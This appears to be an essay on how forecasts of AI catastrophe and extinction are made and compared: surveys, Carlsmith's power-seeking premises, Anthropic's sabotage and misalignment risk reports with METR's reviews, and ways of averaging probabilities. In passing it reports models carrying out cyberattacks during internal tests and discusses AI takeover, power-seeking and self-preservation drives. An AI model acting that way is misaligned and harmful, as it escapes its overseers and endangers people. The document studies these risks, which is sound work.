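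### From fifty deaths to 10% of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts across a wider range of severities. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, whereas in the XPT they were less pessimistic about catastrophe and extinction.

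Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the panel gave separate forecasts for two versions of the next few years. In the slow version AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid version it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

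| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 fall from 62% for the smaller event to between 1% and 5% for the catastrophe. The catastrophe is therefore 12 to 62 times less likely, although it involves about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 needed to qualify as the smaller event. Sufficiently expensive damage also qualifies, even if nobody dies, so the difference in deaths can be even larger. The 2% estimate for the catastrophe isn't directly comparable with the 62%, because it has a different deadline and assumes slow progress.

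Changing the deadline or the assumed pace of progress can move an estimate about as much as some changes of outcome do. Assuming rapid progress multiplies the catastrophe forecast by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The XPT's organisers had found a similar effect in a follow-up survey, where superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. An expert could therefore give 2% for a catastrophe if she expects slow progress and 6% for extinction if she assumes general intelligence, and someone who saw only the two numbers would think she considered extinction more likely than a catastrophe.

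Some LEAP forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose rules that would prevent one that killed 10% of humanity. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

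The institute also calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk separately for each respondent. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. In the rapid case, dividing the medians happens to give the same share, since the experts' median estimates were 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

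Other forecasts in the same wave concern harms not measured in deaths. Experts saw about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today (China and Russia). They also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

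### Three questions in a chain

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, gets from catastrophe to near-extinction in three steps. The first, Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), asks about a fall of that size within any five years, from any cause. The second, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, assumes that such a catastrophe occurs and asks whether an AI failure will be responsible. A third, which Metaculus opened in January 2019, assumes an AI catastrophe and asks whether it will cut the population by 95% or more. The community's answers have stood at 35%, 25% and 30%. Multiplying them gives

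P(AI catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.8%

P(near-extinction from AI) = 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.6%

The third question asks directly for the chance that a catastrophe kills nearly everyone, which a ratio of medians only appears to give. Forecasters also don't have to choose between 0.03% and 0.003%, because no answer in the chain needs to be that small.

But the final 2.6% may not be anyone's opinion either. The three questions had 413, 468 and 309 forecasters, and no one has to answer all of them. People who think AI is harmless can skip the third question, since they don't expect its assumption to come true. The third answer has also varied widely, from 68% among 226 forecasters on an earlier version of the page to the 30% used here. Using 68% and leaving the other answers unchanged would raise the estimate for near-extinction from 2.6% to 6%.

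Near-extinction is also far from the XPT's threshold for extinction, which was a population below 5,000. A 95% fall would leave about 410 million people. The argument about remote populations hardly matters for a fall of that size but is central to extinction, so the 30% doesn't indicate how often a catastrophe would leave nobody alive.

### The Delphi study's top level

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. For a given risk, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on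 "catastrophic" had only 80 left for the other levels, so they couldn't give a high probability to every degree of harm.

With no new measures against the risks, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24. Among the five most severe risks, the highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here. More than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) qualifies, as does a loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, also includes "authoritarian lock-in", a total surveillance state and an "existential threat to humanity" at this level. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts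 had to use the most severe one.

A closer match in LEAP is the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for a single category of risk is still higher, even though its threshold for deaths is stricter. The harms to democracy and privacy may explain some of the difference. The method of averaging may explain more, because the Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians.

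Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the scale. They suspect that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together; for the 18 risks above 10%, the sum would be at least 180%.

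A statement from the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers also worked on the study, listed the deaths, the financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", which left out disasters that cause large financial losses but no deaths. Saeri and colleagues also left out part of a result in their introduction, where they cite the XPT's forecasters as putting extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the domain experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

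### Surveys that merge the outcomes

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Earlier in the survey, respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

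| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run impact, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of several ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the third question should get a lower figure than the first, but it got a higher one. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so luck in who saw which question is unlikely to explain the gap. The same two questions also had medians of 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could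 easily be chance.

The last row is odd in the same way. It has the lowest mean, even though it covers the widest range of bad outcomes and assumes that very capable AI exists, both of which should raise the figure. Because the medians are so similar, Grace and colleagues suggest that by "extremely bad" respondents may have mostly meant extinction or severe disempowerment. It seems at least as likely that many respondents had a general level of worry about AI and gave much the same number whatever the exact outcome. Two milder explanations could each account for part of the pattern, but not all of it. Dividing 100% among five boxes leaves less room for the worst one, and some people may have read the third question as assuming that humans had already lost control.

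When each person sees only one of these questions, the answers are little evidence of how carefully respondents separate outcomes, and what evidence there is is discouraging. XPT participants saw separate questions about catastrophe and extinction, and gave clearly different figures. The AI researchers were never asked about extinction alone. A proper test would ask a random half of a sample about extinction and the other half about disempowerment without extinction, but none of these studies did that.

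Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey behind that figure, later wrote that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Her *FAQ* on the methodology gives some evidence that the share is low, because respondents who added written comments often mentioned other disasters. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 results as the benchmark for AI researchers.

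Kauk put the first of the three questions to 241 language models, whose answers probably echo published surveys of people. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band before the event. A high figure is unsurprising, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell whether the audience thought extinction more likely than the researchers had, or only disempowerment.

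The same is true of a survey of AI safety leaders from February 2026. Before a private summit on existential risk, 59 invitees gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly for holding such views, and the organisers largely agreed.

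Several respondents used the optional comments to examine the question's terms. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad future. Another refused to count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it. A third found the term hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have even today over how we spend our time. In the discussion that followed, one safety researcher gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would end in literal extinction. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of an extinction that starts with a takeover in the next decade. The same researcher would have answered the summit's question with at least 35%.

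## How forecasters express their uncertainty

The safety researcher's 35% and the summit's median of 25% are single figures. Some people give a range instead, or a probability that depends on what happens first. AI companies tend to describe the risk from their own models in words.

### A risk that is "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It described that risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers. The rating doesn't contradict his estimate of ">10% within the next decade", because the report covered only models already in use in the summer of 2025.

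But "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also vague. US intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

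In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, including one in which three models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The two labels therefore overlap, and readers can't tell how much the company thinks the risk has grown.

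Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to reason with. Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. It offers four lines of evidence, such as experience with earlier models, and each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the odds start even and each line alone would lower the probability to 20%, which divides the odds by four. Four independent lines would divide the odds by 256, leaving a probability of 0.4%, but if all four rest on the same tests, the probability stays at 20%.

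METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they had little confidence in how Anthropic had reached that rating. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

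Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This affects how long the rating can last, because good safeguards might carry over to the next model, but a rating based on limited abilities stops applying when a more capable model arrives. Neither the word "low" nor a headline can convey this reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, put the review under a heading in which METR "affirms" that risk is low, which sounds firmer than a best guess.

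METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more non-public data, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a range can mean

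It isn't obvious what the two ends of Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% range for extinction mean, although the range looks more informative than "low". When a forecaster gives a range for a quantity, such as next year's road deaths, we can later check it against the true figure. Hinton's range is for a probability, and we can observe only whether extinction happens, not how probable it was.

Suppose a forecaster gives her P(doom) as 10–20%. She may be undecided between two accounts of how advanced AI would behave, one implying a 10% risk and the other 20%. If she finds them equally believable, she should bet as if the risk were 15%, the average of the two. The ends of the range are then the estimates she would give if she learned which account was right.

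Hana may instead mean that she expects to change her mind after more thought, much as Paul Christiano warned that his 50% could shift from day to day. If she is consistent, her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks a month of reading has a three-in-four chance of taking her to 20% and a one-in-four chance of taking her to 10%, she should already be at 17.5%.

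On a third reading, Hana has what philosophers call an imprecise probability, meaning that no single number represents what she believes. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the catastrophe happens. If her probability were exactly 15%, she would buy the ticket at any price below 15p and sell it at any price above. If her probability is an imprecise 10–20%, she would buy below 10p and sell above 20p, but have no settled preference in between. This seems a fair description of someone with very little evidence, for whom 15% would be too precise.

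However, a forecaster who gives a range instead of a single probability can miss a certain profit. Someone offers Hana, for 12p, the ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, and then, for 82p, a second ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. She may turn both down, because the prices fall within her ranges of 10–20p for the first and 80–90p for the second. Together the tickets cost 94p and are certain to pay £1, so she would miss a profit of 6p. Anyone with a single probability would have bought at least one of them. Hana can avoid this if she knows that both offers are coming, but decisions about AI rarely come in pairs with known prices.

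A bare "10–20%" fits all three readings, and some speakers are probably just rounding. A forecaster who wants to be clearer can give a full distribution, which attaches a weight to each level of risk. Hana might put 40% of her weight on a risk of 1%, 50% on a risk of 10% and 10% on a risk of 60%. For betting, this reduces to

0.4 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 11.4%

More than half of that total comes from the one case in ten in which the danger is very high. Another forecaster could reach 11.4% by believing that the risk is close to 11% whatever happens, and the single figure doesn't distinguish between these two views.

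### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can explain an estimate by calculating it from the probabilities of separate premises. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out six premises that together describe one route to existential catastrophe by 2070. His 14% for a trillion-dollar disaster comes from the probabilities he gave the first four. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying down the column gives the chance that all of them hold.

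| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
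| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest increases in the premises' probabilities can double their product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, gives 10.4%, though none of them rises by more than 12 percentage points.

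The 5% figure covers only one route to doom, so someone who accepted every number in the table and also feared that people would deliberately misuse AI would have a P(doom) above 5%.

Critics think chains like this one push estimates down. Many people are reluctant to answer "99%", even when a step is nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. If someone gives 90% to each of six steps, the product is 53%, and with ten steps it is 35%. The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

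A forecaster can also list the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for doom. If humanity survives only when five things all go right, and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 33% and the probability of doom is 67%. The arithmetic is valid for both kinds of list, but the choice between them affects whether doom or survival looks unlikely, so a careful forecaster would try both.

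### Adding a condition

The same table gives much higher numbers if we assume some of the premises are true, even though Carlsmith's beliefs stay the same. His 5.1% becomes 7.9% if we assume that people can build the systems in the first premise. It becomes 25% if we assume the first three premises, which are that the systems are possible, there are strong incentives to use them, and safe versions are much harder to build.

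In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI risk. Its central estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 15%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence and setting no deadline for the catastrophe. That is about three times Carlsmith's estimate, but less than twice Carlsmith's 7.9%, which rests on a roughly similar assumption. The missing deadline may account for some of the remaining difference.

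Many forecasts come with an assumption about policy. The Delphi study's experts assumed no new measures against the risks, and Christiano's "coin flip" assumed that developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. To get from such a figure to an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs to know how likely the assumption is. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 4% if they regulate strictly, and thinks strict regulation is 70% likely. Her unconditional estimate is

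0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8%

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of doom on the condition that some other event happens first, a headline that reports 20% as her P(doom) misquotes her, because it leaves out the condition. A headline that compares her 20% with a colleague's unconditional 10% and calls him the optimist misrepresents him too, because the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The gap between 20% and 4% measures the benefit of regulation only under some readings of "if". Suppose governments act only after frightening accidents. Inaction is then a sign that AI has stayed fairly safe, so the chance of catastrophe given inaction could be lower than the chance given regulation, even if every rule helps. To estimate a policy's effect, a forecaster has to imagine governments adopting it, or not, in otherwise identical circumstances. Similarly, the difference between LEAP's forecasts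 for slow and rapid AI progress may not be due to speed alone, since a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too.

### When every step is uncertain

One entrant in the Future Fund's contest, a health economist, argued that people who multiply single probabilities together overlook how unsure they are about each one. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed someone builds artificial general intelligence and dropped the 2070 deadline. A computer then created 5,000 synthetic forecasters, each time picking one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplying the answers together.

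Just over half of the results came out below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The distribution is lopsided because each result is a product of several probabilities, and one high answer can't offset a very low one. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100%, the highest possible answer, raises the product only to 7.8%.

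The essay's headline figure, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, was the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. Their ordinary average was about 9.6%. The whole difference comes from the choice of average, because a geometric mean gives very low results much more influence. If the steps are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however unsure anyone is about each step. In the example above, 10% and 100% average 55%, and the products 0.8% and 7.8% average 4.3%. Multiplying five steps at 60% and one at 55% also gives 4.3%.

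Several readers objected that 1.6% could not be a sensible betting probability, and the simulation shows why. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that possibility alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability.

A second objection was that the synthetic forecasters, made by mixing different people's answers, treat a broad difference in outlook as a set of unrelated differences, one at each step. If one real forecaster gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 90%, their overall probabilities are one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers produces 64 combinations, 62 of which match neither person's view, and the average falls to 1.6%. When the author multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric average from 1.6% to 2.3%. He considered this gap tolerable,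 given how uncertain everything else was.

The result also depended heavily on a few people's answers. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

The author reasonably cared less about the 1.6% than about the shape of the distribution. In one of his replies he compared AI risk to buying a house in a town where some homes have bad wiring. Suppose an incompetent electrician wired a fifth of the houses, and those have a 50% chance of catching fire in a given year, while the rest have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired her house faces a 10.8% risk, which is the right figure for pricing her insurance, though no house actually has that risk. Some owners need to rewire at once and the others don't, so it is well worth finding out who the electrician was. He wanted funders to spend much more on working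 out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and suggested studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. The comparison holds only if there is something similar to find out about AI risk, so a distribution over probabilities is of little use until the forecaster says what kind of evidence would narrow it.

### Averaging 0.1% and 30%

The quarrel over the 1.6% comes up whenever someone combines estimates. Suppose two equally credible forecasters give 0.1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is

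(0.1% + 30%) / 2 = 15.05%

For the geometric mean of odds, first convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds are 0.001001 and 0.4286. Multiply them, take the square root, and convert back:

√(0.001001 × 0.4286) = 0.0207, and 0.0207 / 1.0207 = 2.03%

The two averages differ by a factor of more than seven. (Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would give 1.7%, but the same calculation for survival gives 83.6%, and the two don't add up to 100%. Odds avoid that problem.)

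The arithmetic mean is the right choice when the estimates come from rival accounts of the world and one of them is correct. One of the essay's critics gave the example of a game you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is biased, and you don't know whether it lands heads 2% or 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, depending on the second coin, and the arithmetic mean, 25%, is your overall chance. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is therefore worth $5 on average, but someone who relied on the geometric mean of odds, which gives only 9%, would refuse it.

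The geometric mean of the odds suits forecasters who share roughly the same assumptions but misjudge the evidence to different degrees. If one forecaster tends to overstate the odds threefold and another tends to understate them threefold, multiplying their odds and taking the square root cancels the errors exactly. A supporter of this method cites two large comparisons of forecasts in which it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median, but he recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive.

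The median is the middle estimate in a group, regardless of how extreme the others are, so it describes a survey well but is a less reliable guide to action. If 60 people say 0.1% and 40 say 30%, the median is 0.1%. If 20 of the 60 switch to 30%, the median jumps to 30%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 12% to 18%. However, a few very worried people can pull up the arithmetic mean, as they did in Grace and colleagues' survey.

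Very low answers can pull a geometric average down sharply. If the 0.1% in the example were one in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 15%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 2% to 0.07%. An answer of exactly zero would make it zero. The health economist avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

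For a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. People who say 0.1% and people who say 30% differ mostly because they disagree about what advanced AI will be like, not because they misread the same evidence by different amounts, and one side is likely to be badly wrong.

### How far apart forecasters are

A group's average can also hide how much its members disagree. A later analysis of the XPT's individual answers on extinction from AI by 2100 found that the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 specialists in existential risk generally agreed more closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

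Forecasters disagreed more, in relative terms, about closer deadlines. The AI experts' highest estimate for extinction by 2030 was around ten billion times their lowest. Their median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100. This is partly because small probabilities leave more room for large ratios. An estimate of 10% can't be more than ten times too low, since no probability exceeds 100%.

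Ratios of this size overstate some disagreements and understate others. Two superforecasters who put the risk at one in a billion and one in a trillion differ by a factor of 1,000, yet they would support the same policies. Two AI experts who put it at 0.1% and 90% differ by a factor of 900, and the second presumably wants to stop the technology. The very low answers may also partly reflect how the organisers asked the question, since the answer format can shift small probabilities a great deal.

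### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that might explain the spread in P(doom) estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and to report how well they knew various technical terms, but not to estimate P(doom).

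The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks.

These clusters are relevant to the argument about synthetic forecasters. Whether AI systems have goals of their own matters most for Carlsmith's fourth premise, and whether people can switch them off matters for his fifth. If the same people tend to be optimistic about both, combining one person's answer to the fourth with another's answer to the fifth ignores that correlation. The clusters also support using the arithmetic mean, since they look more like rival accounts of AI than errors around a shared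 one.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) He also asked about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

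The evidence for this explanation is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study, and they both knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

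Field also ran a small experiment that tests the idea more directly. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither general intelligence nor existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between the readings were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because a single passage can teach only so much and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, the results don't support the hope that explaining the concepts would bring the two camps together.

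The survey also shows that agreement with a statement is a poor substitute for a probability. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% but keeps hearing 20% could reasonably do so, as could someone who thinks it is 20% but keeps hearing 90%.

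## How the format of the question changes small probabilities

Asking for a probability instead of agreement avoids that problem, but respondents still have to give the probability in some format. In a side study to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that for very unlikely events, changing the format can shift the answer by much more than the gap between the median superforecaster and the median expert.

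### Two answers from the same people

The institute wanted to compare its forecasters with the public, so it recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They answered the extinction questions in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the two groups in the tournament. The graduates' median for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. The institute's research director recalled wondering whether he could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet, in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

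Karger's team then surveyed the same respondents again. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of each disaster as "1 in X".

| Median forecast by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Lower by a factor of |
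|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 164 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government would put AI near the top of its list of dangers if it believed the first number, but might rank it below common accidents such as falls from ladders if it believed the second. AI's share of the total risk changed far less, from two fifths to a half. People's comparisons between risks may therefore depend less on the question's format than the numbers themselves do, though these shares are ratios of medians and are only weak evidence of what individuals thought.

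### What could have moved the answers

The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, and anything lower needs decimals, so *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for very low probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 2% because it looks small. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who was asked for her P(doom) on a New York Times podcast while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist, so the risk wasn't zero but "maybe like 15%".

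People also favour certain round answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned survey respondents to type a percentage, mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%, or use a similar line with a magnifier. Both lines produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did, especially among people less comfortable with numbers.

Rounding can make a survey look more precise than it is. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT noticed that the confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower. Another commenter suggested that rounding might explain this. If many people write exactly 1%, the median will be 1% in almost any similar sample, even if their beliefs range from 0.6% to 1.4%.

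The second survey had a different weakness, anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Both of its medians were within a factor of three of the odds given for a newborn becoming president. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several respondents simply chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they may have had a very poor sense of the probability, or may have been trying to say that the risk was tiny. In the second case, an answer of "1 in 15 million" means only that the respondent considered the risk about as unlikely as the rarest example shown.

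Many people also have little feel for numbers this small. Karger suspects that they often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, though the first is 6,000 times larger. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, says that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The "1 in X" format can also confuse people, because a larger X means a smaller risk. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500, so a few respondents may have written a large number to express a large risk.

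How easily people can picture an unlikely event also affects how seriously they take it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. They took the suspect's claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. Films have made it easy for most of us to picture machines wiping out humanity, which could raise estimates when the question gives no examples.

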